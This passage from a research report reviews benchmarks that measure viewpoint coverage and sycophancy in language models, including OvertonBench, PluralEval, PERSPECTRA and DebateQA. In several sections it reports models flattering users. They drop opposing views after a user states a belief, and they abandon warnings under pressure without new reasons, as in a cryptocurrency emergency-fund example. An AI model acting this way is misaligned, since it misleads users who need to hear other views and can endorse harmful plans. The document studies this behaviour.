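The rank correlation between these two lists is about 0.26. It was calculated for this report from the published scores, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues do not report it. Without Claude 3.7 Sonnet the correlation rises to 0.68, so one bad prediction accounts for much of the mismatch. Eight models are also too few for a precise estimate. Still, the scores give little reason to trust the judge's ranking of a group of new models.

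Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend using the judge as a first filter, then having people rate the models that pass. They point out that three of the judge's top four models are also in the human top four. Four models picked at random from the eight would include two of the human top four on average. Keeping only the judge's top four would have retained Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people ranked seventh, and dropped Llama 3.3, which they ranked third. The judge's errors did not differ significantly by participants' sex or ethnicity, and differed only slightly by political party.

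The researchers also used the judge to score three then-new models, which their companies have since replaced, on the political questions. xAI's Grok-4 got 0.348, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 got 0.327 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 0.188, the lowest score of all 11 models. The comparison with the older models is weak because the published list appears to combine the judge's scores for the new models with human scores for the old ones. The list puts o4-mini first with 0.362, but the judge scored it at 0.299, lower than Grok-4 and GPT-5.1.

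Other researchers already use this kind of automated scoring. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates models trained to cover more viewpoints by having a model judge predict the participants' ratings. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking such judges against people, especially on views the judge may be unfamiliar with.

### Coverage and political neutrality

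Because OvertonBench includes questions and answers from Model Slant, Poole-Dayan and colleagues could compare a model's coverage with Americans' judgments of its political slant. Across models, the correlation between coverage and neutrality was −0.41, so models that people found more neutral tended to represent fewer viewpoints. For example, o4-mini had the highest coverage on the political questions but was the second most slanted model in the Model Slant ranking. The researchers suggest there may be a trade-off between coverage and neutrality.

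The correlation is based on only seven models. If coverage and neutrality were unrelated, a sample this small would still show a correlation at least this strong about 36 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.89 to 0.50, so the data fit a strong trade-off, no relationship or a moderate positive one. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), which proposes a general framework for evaluating language models, nevertheless cites this result as "proving" that pluralism is more than safe, centrist output.

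That conclusion is probably right, but individual answers support it better than the correlation does. For example, Llama 4 Maverick's answer on carbon emissions took a moderate position, and only the cluster of three felt represented by it.

If there is a trade-off, it may come partly from the rating question. People may feel better represented by an answer that takes their side than by one that describes all sides fairly. Slanted answers would then score well with the clusters they agree with, while neutral answers would fall just short of 4 with everyone. The existing data could help test this. Seven models and 15 questions make 105 answers, and comparing slant with coverage across these would be far more informative than comparing seven averages, even though answers from the same model or to the same question are not independent.

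## PluralEval: atomic opinions taken from online discussions

PluralEval, which Mundada and colleagues presented at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, can test a new model without the new human ratings that OvertonBench requires. It takes its reference set from existing online discussions and uses a language model to do the matching.

The discussions are in WildSCOPE, a dataset of about 1,200 threads from Reddit. Reddit users post questions and stories in themed forums, where others comment and vote the comments up or down. Mundada and colleagues used three forums: AskEconomics, AskPolitics and AITA. In AITA, short for "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong.

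### From comments to a score

PluralEval first splits every comment in a thread into atomic opinions. This helps because a comment often contains several opinions, while an item in a model's answer usually contains one. It then clusters opinions that express the same view and summarises each cluster. These summaries are the reference set. A language model acts as the matcher and judges which of the summarised viewpoints an answer expresses.

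In an invented AITA thread, a passenger who paid for a window seat refuses to give it up to a parent who wants to sit beside a small child. Six people comment.

| Comment | Votes | Atomic opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | The poster paid for the seat and can keep it. The airline should have seated the family together. |
| 2 | 80 | The parent should have booked earlier. |
| 3 | 30 | The poster had a right to the seat. A kind person would have moved anyway. |
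| 4 | 15 | A small child needs a parent close by. |
| 5 | −5 | It was only a window, so the poster should have moved. |
| 6 | 10 | It depends on how politely the poster refused. |

The eight atomic opinions form six clusters because the poster's right to the seat appears in comments 1 and 3, and comments 3 and 5 both favour moving. Suppose a model then lists four opinions about the conflict after each of two prompts, a neutral one and one in which the poster adds "I think I was right to stay in my seat".

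| Viewpoint | Sides with the poster? | Vote score | In the neutral answer? | In the answer after the stated belief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The poster had a right to the seat | Yes | 150 | Yes | Yes |
| B. The airline is to blame | Yes | 120 | No | Yes |
| C. The parent should have booked earlier | Yes | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| D. The poster should have been kind and moved | No | 25 | Yes | No |
| E. A small child needs a parent close by | No | 15 | No | No |
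| F. It depends on how the poster refused | Neither | 10 | No | No |

The neutral answer's fourth item, that the cabin crew could have found another solution, matches none of the six viewpoints. The answer therefore has a coverage of 3/6 (0.50), a precision of 3/4 (0.75) and an F1 of 0.60.

### Asking for a list

The number of items in the list matters a great deal. In the paper's public peer review, one reviewer thought the coverage experiment pooled *k* separate answers, and objected that a real user sees only one. Mundada and colleagues replied that they ask the model to list *k* opinions in a single response, for example "10 potential opinions for situation X", to imitate a user who deliberately asks what other people might think.

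Some users do ask for a range of opinions, but the passenger in the invented thread would more likely tell the story and ask "Was I wrong?" The model might reply with a verdict and one reason, even if it could list ten views on request. PluralEval's coverage score wouldn't show this, because it only measures what a model can list when asked for a range. Mundada and colleagues agree that testing ordinary single answers would be valuable and leave it to future work.

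Asking for a fixed number of opinions also limits the score. If each item matches at most one viewpoint, *k* items can cover at most *k* of the *n* viewpoints in the reference set:

$$\text{Coverage}\le\frac{k}{n}\qquad(k\le n)$$

In the window-seat thread, the limit is 4/6, or 0.67, so the neutral answer's 0.50 is three quarters of the best possible score. With ten items and 25 viewpoints, even a perfect list gets only 0.40. Precision has no such limit, so the highest possible F1 is $2k/(n+k)$, or 0.57 here. A low score may therefore be due more to the length of the thread than to the model.

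When every matched item expresses a different viewpoint, coverage and precision also contain the same information. If *m* items match, then

$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{m}{n}=\frac{m}{k}\times\frac{k}{n}=\text{Precision}\times\frac{k}{n}$$

In the example, 0.75 × 4/6 = 0.50. Precision and coverage depart from this relationship only when items repeat a viewpoint, which raises precision without raising coverage, or when one item matches several viewpoints. The second case can push coverage above *k*/*n*. This may happen because the model wrote an item that expresses several viewpoints, because two clusters overlap, or because the matcher accepts matches too easily.

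The limit makes comparisons between forums risky. With ten items, the limit is 0.83 for a thread with 12 viewpoints and 0.25 for one with 40, so a model could appear less pluralistic in one forum only because people there raised more points. Comparing two models on the same threads with the same *k* avoids this problem, as does comparing one model's answers with and without a stated belief. Reporting coverage as a share of *k*/*n* would also help.

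### How many opinions can a model list?

An earlier study, *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?* (Hayati, Lee and colleagues, 2023), tested the same ability without fixing the reference set in advance. The researchers asked models for as many opinions as possible on statements such as "It's good to be a hard worker". For each opinion, the model gave a stance (agree or disagree), a reason, and a few "criteria", words for the values behind the opinion, such as "productivity" or "burnout". GPT-4 grouped criteria with similar meanings, and the researchers counted the groups.

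To find out when a model runs out of new views, the researchers asked it for more opinions three at a time, up to 20. The median number of criteria groups for statements about social norms was 8 for agreeing opinions and 7 for disagreeing ones. It was only 4 or 5 for whether a text was hate speech. So a longer list doesn't always bring more views, and a model's coverage can stop rising well before it reaches *k*/*n*.

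The prompt also affects how many opinions a model lists. GPT-4 gave an average of 9.9 opinions when the prompt included one worked example with ten opinions, but 6.8 without an example. The range a model shows in a test like PluralEval therefore depends partly on the prompt.

Hayati and colleagues then paid crowdworkers to write at least three opinions for each stance on 100 social-norm statements and 67 claims from Change My View, a Reddit debate forum. The first two number columns show the average number of criteria groups per statement, and the last column is GPT-4's average divided by the human average.

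| Statements | Stance | People | GPT-4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms | Agree | 9.17 | 8.14 | 0.89 |
| Social norms | Disagree | 10.04 | 7.91 | 0.79 |
| Change My View | Agree | 10.56 | 7.86 | 0.74 |
| Change My View | Disagree | 11.00 | 8.30 | 0.75 |

One person typically produced fewer groups than GPT-4, but two people together produced as many or more. Hayati and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is roughly on par with people, with slightly lower recall.

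"Recall" is misleading here, because the table compares how many groups each side produced, not how many they shared. Any number of GPT-4's eight groups, from none to all, could be among the nine that people gave. The ratios are therefore only a rough upper limit on coverage, as *k*/*n* is. Hayati and colleagues also compared the most frequent criteria words, and GPT-4's matched people's 46 percent of the time for agreeing opinions and 40 percent for disagreeing ones. These figures may overstate the agreement, since GPT-4 also extracted the criteria from the human texts. When disagreeing with a social norm, people most often cited personal growth, while the models tended to cite freedom and autonomy.

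PluralEval improves on this by checking a model's opinions against particular human ones. It also uses finer units than criteria. The criterion "safety" could be a reason for the passenger to move or a reason to stay buckled in, and the two can be told apart only if their stances differ.

### Coverage when the user reveals a belief

The first of PluralEval's three experiments tests sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user's beliefs. The researchers asked each model for a list of opinions twice, once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt that stated the user's belief. They used only threads with enough contradictory viewpoints, because omitting opposing views can't lower recall unless the reference set contains them. Each model's result is the change in recall from its neutral answer, which controls for differences in baseline recall.

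When users revealed a belief, coverage fell, and the models disproportionately left out opposing views, even though the users had asked for a range of opinions. Someone who states a position and then asks what others think particularly needs to hear the opposing views.

In the window-seat thread, the second answer replaces "the poster should have been kind and moved" with "the airline is to blame". Total coverage stays at 0.50, but coverage of views supporting the poster rises from 2/3 to 3/3, while coverage of views against the poster falls from 1/2 to 0/2. A list of fixed length can lose every opposing view without changing its overall score if it replaces them with supporting views from the thread. Scoring the two sides separately is therefore more informative than a single total.

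Mundada and colleagues link the effect to training on human feedback. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't separate this training from other possible causes. A reviewer suggested testing open models before and after it, and the researchers agreed that this was important future work. Without that test, the drop could also come from the original training text, in which people who state an opinion may often get replies from others who share it.

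The user's politics may also matter. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 5,376 human debates as conversations with a model and ran nearly 150,000 more with simulated users. They tested four open Qwen and Llama models. The models accepted arguments from left-leaning users more often than from right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position. For example, both users might oppose a tax increase, one because it burdens workers and the other because the state is overreaching.

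This outcome differs from coverage, since a model can reject a user's argument and still list few alternatives. But it suggests that an average over all revealed beliefs could hide a large loss for some users and a small one for others. When Elbouanani and colleagues trained models further on different political texts, the pattern largely disappeared or reversed.

### Judging which views are popular

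In the other two experiments, the model receives the viewpoints and estimates how popular they are. In the second, it ranks a thread's cluster summaries by the number of upvotes it expects them to have, and Mundada and colleagues compare its ranking with the real votes. The task simulates a question from a user who knows the possible opinions and wants to know which are most widely accepted. The models did not rank the viewpoints accurately, and a stated belief distorted their judgments further.

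In the third experiment, the model compares only two viewpoints from a thread, the most popular cluster and a randomly chosen cluster with a lower vote score, and has to pick the more popular one. A reviewer worried that some pairs might differ by a single vote, such as 301 to 300. The researchers replied that the average gap was 64.7 votes in AskEconomics, 101.2 in AITA and 144.3 in AskPolitics.

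An average doesn't rule out close pairs, because a few viral comments can raise it a lot. In a more convincing follow-up check, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 random pairs of clusters from AITA that differed by at least 10 votes. It chose correctly 77.4 percent of the time with a neutral prompt and 71.2 percent when the prompt contained a belief.

Guessing would get 50 percent, so the belief removed nearly a quarter of the model's advantage over chance. The certainty of this result depends on the number of pairs. With 400 pairs, for instance, a fall of 6.2 points would be barely statistically significant if the two conditions were separate samples. The check covers only one model and one forum.

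These experiments matter for pluralism because a model that lists every view but misjudges their popularity can make a fringe position look mainstream. Sycophantic errors of this kind may be especially hard to notice, since a user might see a complete list of views and still wrongly conclude that most people agree with them.

### What the votes measure

Each Reddit comment has a vote score, and PluralEval gives that score to every atomic opinion it extracts from the comment. A cluster's popularity is the sum of its opinions' scores. View A, for example, gets 120 from comment 1 and 30 from comment 3, for a total of 150. The researchers don't normalise the sums because they only compare clusters within a thread.

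This is simple, but it counts some votes more than once. The six comments have a combined score of 250, while the six clusters total 400, because comments 1 and 3 each contain two opinions. View B ranks second only because its holder also made a popular point about the poster's rights. Voters may have liked both points or ignored the one about the airline. Long comments with many opinions will have the most influence on the answer key.

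View D shows a different problem. Comment 5 supports it, but other users voted the comment down, so one more supporter lowered the view's score from 30 to 25. Reddit votes measure how the audience received each comment, which depends partly on how funny, early or rude it was. They don't count the people who hold a view, and one person can vote for several comments in the same cluster. A model that failed to predict these scores might still estimate public opinion well.

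The votes could still help address an objection to the main coverage score. A reviewer pointed out that PluralEval mostly records whether a view is present, not how prevalent it is, so a view from a few comments counts as much as a very popular one. The reviewer thought this was a poor fit for the Overton window, which depends on public acceptance. Mundada and colleagues replied that recent work on language models defines Overton pluralism without weights, and named the OvertonBench paper by Poole-Dayan and colleagues as an exception that also tries weighting. They added that their second and third experiments account for popularity.

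The reply about terminology is fair, since Sorensen and colleagues' definition gives every reasonable view the same status. But the popularity experiments don't address the reviewer's concern, which was whether a model's own answer leaves out common views or rare ones. They test whether a model can estimate support for views it is given. PluralEval could already report vote-weighted coverage alongside the unweighted figure.

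The window-seat thread shows why the weighted score shouldn't replace the plain score. The neutral answer covers views with 255 of the 400 votes, for a weighted coverage of 0.64. The sycophantic answer leaves out the opposing views but covers 350 votes and scores 0.88, because most votes went to views that support the poster.

### Can the reference set and the matcher be trusted?

The reviewers liked the paper, but one asked for evidence that people would find an answer with a higher PluralEval score more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues replied that precision, recall and F1 are well-established measures and that their contribution is an automatic way to build the reference set. They also argued that a direct test would be hard because annotators would need to know every viewpoint in the crowd to judge whether an answer covered enough of them.

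OvertonBench avoids this difficulty by asking participants only whether an answer represents their own view. To check PluralEval in a similar way, researchers could ask people which cluster summary is closest to their opinion and then have them rate how well the model's answer represents them. If people still felt unrepresented when the matcher had found their view in the answer, PluralEval would be measuring whether answers mention a view rather than whether they represent the people who hold it. The standard formulas can't settle that question because their results are only as meaningful as the matches used to calculate them.

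Two annotators checked 100 of the matcher's judgments, half from each class, and agreed with 80 percent of them. Most of the errors came from the matcher treating subtly different opinions on the same topic as the same opinion. In the window-seat thread, for example, it might match "the cabin crew could have found another solution" with "the airline is to blame", which would raise the neutral answer's coverage from 0.50 to 0.67.

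Mundada and colleagues argue that the matcher's leniency doesn't affect comparisons between models because it applies to all of them. That follows only if the models make near misses equally often. A model that writes vague, on-topic items would benefit more than one that writes precise ones. The error rate among accepted matches is also higher than 80 percent agreement suggests. For example, if the matcher accepted 50 of the 100 pairs and all 20 errors were lenient, 40 percent of its accepted matches would be wrong.

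A reviewer also asked whether the clusters are distinct, since "morally right" and "socially acceptable" might be two names for one viewpoint. In response, the researchers cited a human evaluation in which annotators preferred the researchers' clusters to those of a leading method based on language models 65.5 percent of the time. This is encouraging, but a pairwise comparison doesn't measure how many duplicates remain.

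Splitting the viewpoints more finely also lowers the limit on coverage. If someone split view D into "moving would have been kind" and "moving would have cost little", the reference set would grow to seven viewpoints and the limit for a list of four would fall from 0.67 to 0.57. Publishing the number of clusters in each thread would show readers how much of a low score comes from fine splitting.

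The objection to using Reddit is harder to answer. A reviewer noted that its users are disproportionately male and differ from the public in their politics. Mundada and colleagues replied that many language datasets rely on Reddit because it offers natural discussion and votes on a large scale. They promised to acknowledge the skew and describe their results as specific to Reddit, and pointed out that PluralEval could use comments from anywhere.

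Describing the results as platform-specific is the right solution, though it narrows what they mean. Wu and Bodhwani argue that a claim about pluralism has to state whose preferences define success. PluralEval uses the preferences of people who chose to comment in three English-language forums and whose comments were still there when the researchers collected them. A model that scores high in AskPolitics can list the views found there but might still miss views that are common among people who never use Reddit. OvertonBench has a more representative sample but only about 60 people per question, so the two benchmarks have almost opposite weaknesses.

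### Should pluralism be judged by how a model handles disagreement?

PluralEval reveals a belief once and then counts views, but a real user may also argue with the answer. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that pluralism matters most when this happens. They think current measures treat pluralism as a property of a set of responses, while each user sees one response at a time, shaped by what that user has just said. If a model agrees with everyone, its answers will be diverse across the population even though no user sees a view different from their own.

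The argument is strongest against distributional pluralism, which compares many answers with a population. It is weaker against Overton pluralism, because Sorensen and colleagues define that as a property of a single answer. PluralEval's first experiment also shows that researchers can measure coverage after a user has stated a belief, but they can't tell from coverage alone whether a model changes its position for a good reason or because the user insisted.

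Vishwarupe and colleagues propose the Pluralistic Repair Score to measure this. It applies to replies that follow pressure, meaning that the user repeats a demand or expresses displeasure without offering new evidence. If $T$ is the set of such replies, then

$$\text{PRS}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}S_t\,G_t\,R_t$$

$S_t$ is 1 if the reply acknowledges that its perspective is partial. $G_t$ is 1 if it mentions an opposing view or contrary evidence. $R_t$ is 1 if the model holds its position with a justification or revises it for a new reason, 0 if it gives in, and a value in between for mixed cases. The score is the product of the three terms, so a reply that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

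In their worked example, a user plans to put an entire emergency fund into one cryptocurrency. The model first warns that such a fund should be stable and easy to withdraw. The user replies, "You're being too cautious", and asks for confirmation, and the model says going ahead makes sense. A coverage test that pooled both replies would credit the model with both the cautious and the confident view. The repair score is 0 because the model gave up its warning without a reason.

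Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote 198 two-turn conversations of this kind on subjects such as health, finance and relationships. They ran all 198 on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 of them on GPT-4o. Three outside annotators coded the replies.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that moved towards the user's view | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Revisions that gave a new reason | 18.4% | 11.2% |
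| Revisions that simply gave in | 49.1% | 62.3% |
| Mean repair score | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Claude did best on disputed factual claims (0.34) and worst on relationships (0.14), a common subject on AITA. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest that models can rely on evidence in factual disputes but not in conflicts of values.

The study supports the claim that these models often yield to pressure, but the exact scores are unreliable. Claude acknowledged a partial perspective in 11.6 percent of its replies to pressure. Every other reply has $S_t=0$ and scores zero, so the mean can't be higher than 0.116, but the published mean is 0.21. A mean of 0.21 would be possible if $S_t$ came from Claude's first replies, 24.7 percent of which acknowledged a partial perspective, but the published formula doesn't define $S_t$ that way.

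The design also makes good revisions rare. The user never supplies new evidence, so the model must produce its own reason for changing its answer, and the annotators coded ambiguous cases as giving in. In a third of the conversations, the user's claim was broadly correct, so a model that moved towards it may have been right to do so.

Vishwarupe and colleagues present the score as an addition to coverage, because a model could firmly defend one opposing view and never mention the other eight. They suggest adding a pressure turn to existing benchmarks. In PluralEval, a researcher could ask the model for a list of views, have the user object to the ones they disagree with, and ask again. The change in coverage of those opposing views would show how much disagreement the model still expresses after the objection. Vishwarupe and colleagues also acknowledge that annotators from different backgrounds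 may disagree about what counts as a principled reason.

Another test on AITA checks for sycophancy without a second turn. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) has a model judge the same conflict as told by each of the two people involved. A model that tells both narrators they did nothing wrong is probably siding with whoever is speaking. The paper also points out that users who announce a plan that could harm someone may take a neutral answer as approval. In such a case, a list of every view in the thread could get full marks on PluralEval and still be a bad answer.

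## PERSPECTRA and DebateQA: can a model tell which opinions a text contains?

PluralEval's matcher agreed with human annotators on 80 percent of the pairs they checked. The effect of the other 20 percent on a coverage score depends on which kinds of errors they are. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models identify the opinions in a text by giving them texts whose opinions are already known and asking which ones are there.

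### Texts with known opinions

The opinions come from Kialo, a debate website where users arrange short arguments for and against a claim. Nie and colleagues took 762 opinions on 100 topics, 373 pro and 389 con. For example, one argument for giving everyone in the United States a right to basic healthcare is that it would save many lives, and one argument against is that it could cause a shortage of doctors.

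Kialo's arguments average only 14 words and don't read like ordinary conversation. The researchers therefore collected up to 2,000 Reddit comments per topic and used a program to find the five closest in meaning to each opinion. GPT-4o then expanded each opinion five times, borrowing style and detail from the comments. This produced 3,810 arguments of about 98 words each. Annotators checked 100 of them and rated their faithfulness to the original opinion 4.92 out of 5 on average. They rated the best-matching Reddit comments only 3.31 for relevance to the topic, so GPT-4o often had little to borrow. Real Reddit comments are probably messier than these imitations.

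The benchmark has three tasks, each with 500 test items. In the counting task, the model counts the distinct opinions in a paragraph that joins several arguments, some of which express the same opinion. In the matching task, it reads one argument and picks the original opinion from a list of all the opinions on that topic. In the stance task, it identifies whether most of the arguments in a mixed paragraph are pro or con.

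| Model | Exact count | Average counting error | Right opinion | Right side | Overall stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 3.17 | 6.0% | 10.4% | 29.6% |
| Falcon3 7B | 15.8% | 2.28 | 66.2% | 77.4% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.8% | 1.19 | 78.8% | 91.2% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 35.2% | 1.25 | 72.2% | 80.4% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.6% | 1.26 | 83.6% | 92.4% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 28.6% | 1.62 | 71.6% | 86.0% | 67.6% |
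| QwQ 32B | 36.2% | 0.97 | 72.0% | 80.2% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 23.6% | 2.24 | 66.6% | 84.8% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 32.6% | 1.21 | 66.0% | 89.4% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 31.2% | 1.48 | 85.4% | 95.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 1.38 | 74.8% | 81.2% | 76.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 34.0% | 0.94 | 71.6% | 81.6% | 72.8% |
| People | 44.0% | 1.01 | 90.6% | 94.3% | 85.6% |

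These models are all old now, and newer ones would probably do better. Llama 3.1 also seems to have failed to reply in the required form, since random guessing would get about half the sides right.

Nie and colleagues' claim that people beat every model by a clear margin is true of exact counts, exact matches and overall stance. But two models had a smaller average counting error than people, and one picked the right side slightly more often. People got the exact count less than half the time, which suggests the answer key is part of the problem. Kialo's users decided where one opinion ends and the next begins, and a careful reader may divide the same paragraph differently.

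### Overcounting, near matches and concessions

All 12 models gave a wrong count for 47 of the paragraphs. Of these 564 wrong replies, 71.5 percent were too high, 24.6 percent were too low, and the rest were unusable. One of these paragraphs contained eight arguments about schools and mental health that came from four opinions. Four of the eight were differently worded versions of the same point, that pressure to conform harms students. The models seem to have counted new wordings as new opinions. These 47 paragraphs are the hardest items, so the figures don't show how often models overcount in general.

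Some mismatches in the second task are hard to call errors. One argument defended trophy hunting on the grounds that it funds conservation and brings money to local communities. Only "Trophy hunting helps conservation efforts" counts as correct in the answer key, but "Trophy hunting benefits local communities" was also on the list. GPT-4o had added the second point when it expanded the first. A coverage test would rightly count both.

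Nie and colleagues conclude that models rarely confuse the two sides and, when they err, mostly choose a neighbouring opinion on the right side. Their table supports this for only some models. GPT-4o missed the right opinion in 25.2 percent of all cases, and in 18.8 percent of all cases it missed the right side too. Unusable or misnumbered replies may explain part of this, because the model had to answer with the opinion's position in a list numbered from zero.

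In the stance task, all the models failed on the same 34 paragraphs, and 20 of these contained a clear concession followed by a rebuttal ("although X, Y"). For instance, several arguments for legalising cannabis admitted health risks or high taxes, then argued that legalisation would end the black market and reduce imprisonment. Models labelled such paragraphs as con. It is plausible that the concessions misled the models, but Nie and colleagues don't report how common concessions were in the paragraphs that models got right. GPT-4o may have often used "while" and "although" in those too.

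Concessions matter for coverage because balanced answers contain many of them. Suppose an answer about the car-free city centre says, "Although shopkeepers fear losing customers who drive, the centre should close to cars." One matcher might count both the shopkeepers' view and the view the answer argues for, while another might count only the second. Researchers therefore need to tell the matcher whether a conceded view counts.

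### What matching errors do to a coverage score

The matching task always includes a correct option, so it can't measure how often a model finds an opinion in a text that doesn't contain it. The rate of this error strongly affects coverage scores.

Let $R$ be an answer's true coverage. The matcher accepts a share $t$ of the true matches and a share $f$ of the false ones. Views that the answer expresses make up a share $R$ of the reference set and contribute $tR$ to the score. Views that it leaves out make up $1-R$ and contribute $f(1-R)$ by mistake:

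$$\text{Observed coverage}=tR+f(1-R)=f+(t-f)R$$

With $t=0.95$ and $f=0.35$, an answer that expresses none of the views scores 0.35, one with a true coverage of 0.40 scores 0.59, and one with a true coverage of 0.60 scores 0.71. The gap between the last two shrinks from 20 points to 12 because the formula multiplies every gap by $t-f$, which is 0.60 here.

These error rates would produce 80 percent agreement with people on a sample split equally between true and false matches, since (0.95 + 0.65)/2 = 0.80. Rates of $t=0.80$ and $f=0.20$ would produce the same agreement, but the two answers would then score 0.44 and 0.56, which is the same 12-point gap with both scores 15 points lower. An agreement figure from a balanced sample therefore shows how much the matcher compresses differences, but not whether its scores are too high or too low.

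On an unbalanced sample, a high agreement rate can be nearly meaningless. Chen and Choi (2024), in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, had to decide whether web documents contained particular perspectives on contentious questions. Only 16.8 percent of their 542 hand-labelled pairs were matches, so a matcher that never reported a match would have been right 83 percent of the time. The task was also hard for people, whose agreement on the 176 pairs used to check consistency was 0.56 on Cohen's kappa.

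Measured error rates differ a lot between tasks, and a model that matches opinions may be too lenient or too strict, so it needs to be checked on the task at hand. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models judge feedback on students' faulty programs. Most of the models accepted over 96 percent of the valid comments but typically rejected fewer than 25 percent of the invalid ones. If a matcher of opinions were that lenient, a 20-point gap in coverage would shrink to about 4 points. *The Great Nugget Recall*, which studied a task closer to coverage scoring, found GPT-4o a little stricter than human assessors. On one set of questions, GPT-4o found full support for 27.2 percent of the reference points, compared with 35.6 percent for the assessors.

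Once researchers know $t$ and $f$, they can reverse the formula:

$$R=\frac{\text{Observed coverage}-f}{t-f}$$

This turns 0.59 back into (0.59 − 0.35)/0.60 = 0.40. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests. It requires a sample that both people and the matcher have labelled. In one of the paper's examples, researchers would need about 200 such labels to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 points.

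### When the ranking is wrong too

If $t$ and $f$ are the same for every model and $t$ is larger than $f$, the errors shrink the gaps between models but keep them in the right order on average. Equal rates across models are a big assumption. Suppose the weaker of the two answers above is long and vague, which raises $f$ to 0.60 for that answer alone. Its observed coverage is then 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.74, higher than the better answer's 0.71.

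Length alone could raise $f$ this much if the matcher checks each sentence separately, as the entailment models in *Modular Pluralism* do. If each sentence has a 4 percent chance of falsely matching a given view, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false match is 34 percent for ten sentences and 56 percent for twenty.

Padding can sway model judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that adding harmless filler to an answer produced a verbosity bias of 0.547 in a small Qwen3 model and about 0.13 in stronger models from MiniMax. Those judges compared answers rather than matching opinions, so the numbers don't apply directly here, but they suggest that a better matcher reduces the problem without removing it.

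*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example of a reversed ranking. On biology exam questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but a judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. The judge was far worse at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers for Gemma, with a $t-f$ of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind. A method that used separate human labels for each model ranked them correctly but overstated Gemma's lead.

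So a benchmark that compares models should estimate the matcher's errors for each model, even if overall agreement is high. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that judges of rating-scale data could produce many false differences between systems when standard measures of agreement with people were as high as 0.90. This also applies to a judge that predicts ratings, as OvertonBench's does.

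### DebateQA: predicting the reference text

*DEBATEQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the yes-or-no match. It has 2,941 debatable questions with 10,873 "partial answers", about 3.7 per question. Each partial answer consists of a short point of view and a longer explanation. For "Does birth order influence personality traits?", one point of view is that firstborns score higher on intelligence.

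The questions came from two existing datasets and from websites. For each question, the researchers retrieved three to five documents from web domains they considered trustworthy, such as .gov and .edu. GPT-4 extracted the points of view from these documents and explained each one. Three annotators checked whether the documents supported each partial answer and whether it addressed the question. The researchers removed 767 partial answers that at least two annotators rejected.

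To score an answer, a small language model reads it, followed by the instruction "Please restate." The researchers then measure how well that model predicts the text of each partial answer. The measure is perplexity. For a partial answer with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_N$ and a model's answer $A$:

$$\text{Perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(y_i\mid A,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\right)$$

If the small model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4, and if it predicts every token perfectly, the perplexity is 1. An answer that already contains a viewpoint should make the matching partial answer easier to predict, so a lower score is better. The published formula for a question's score adds up the perplexities of its partial answers, but the reported scores must be averages. Questions have 3.7 partial answers on average, and each perplexity is at least 1, so summed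 scores would average at least 3.7, but GPT-4o scored 3.07.

This method needs no threshold, so an answer that half expresses a view can get partial credit. It also takes little compute, because the scoring model can be as small as GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. To test the method, Xu and colleagues had three annotators compare five models' answers to 100 questions. The perplexity score had a correlation of 0.825 with the resulting human ranking, compared with 0.706 for GPT-4o's ratings of the answers and 0.398 for its counts of the viewpoints. The poor result for counting is consistent with PERSPECTRA, where models also had trouble counting viewpoints.

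However, the annotators were also told to prefer answers that acknowledged the controversy and gave specific, credible evidence for each view. The 0.825 therefore measures agreement about the overall quality of answers to debatable questions, not just their coverage, and long, detailed answers would do well on most of those criteria.

### Length and other weaknesses

Longer answers almost always scored better on DebateQA. The table lists seven of the 12 models, scored with Qwen2 0.5B.

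| Model | Average length (tokens) | Perplexity score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 434 | 3.07 |
| Llama 3 70B | 432 | 3.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 395 | 3.12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 252 | 4.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 199 | 4.63 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 141 | 5.28 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 72 | 6.56 |

Ranking the 12 models by answer length gives nearly the same order as ranking them by score (rank correlation 0.97, calculated here from the published figures). Longer answers may contain more views, but when Xu and colleagues told the models to write answers of equal length, GPT-4o's large lead over GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet narrowed. They compared other simple measures with the human ranking, but not length, so it is unclear how much the perplexity score adds to a word count.

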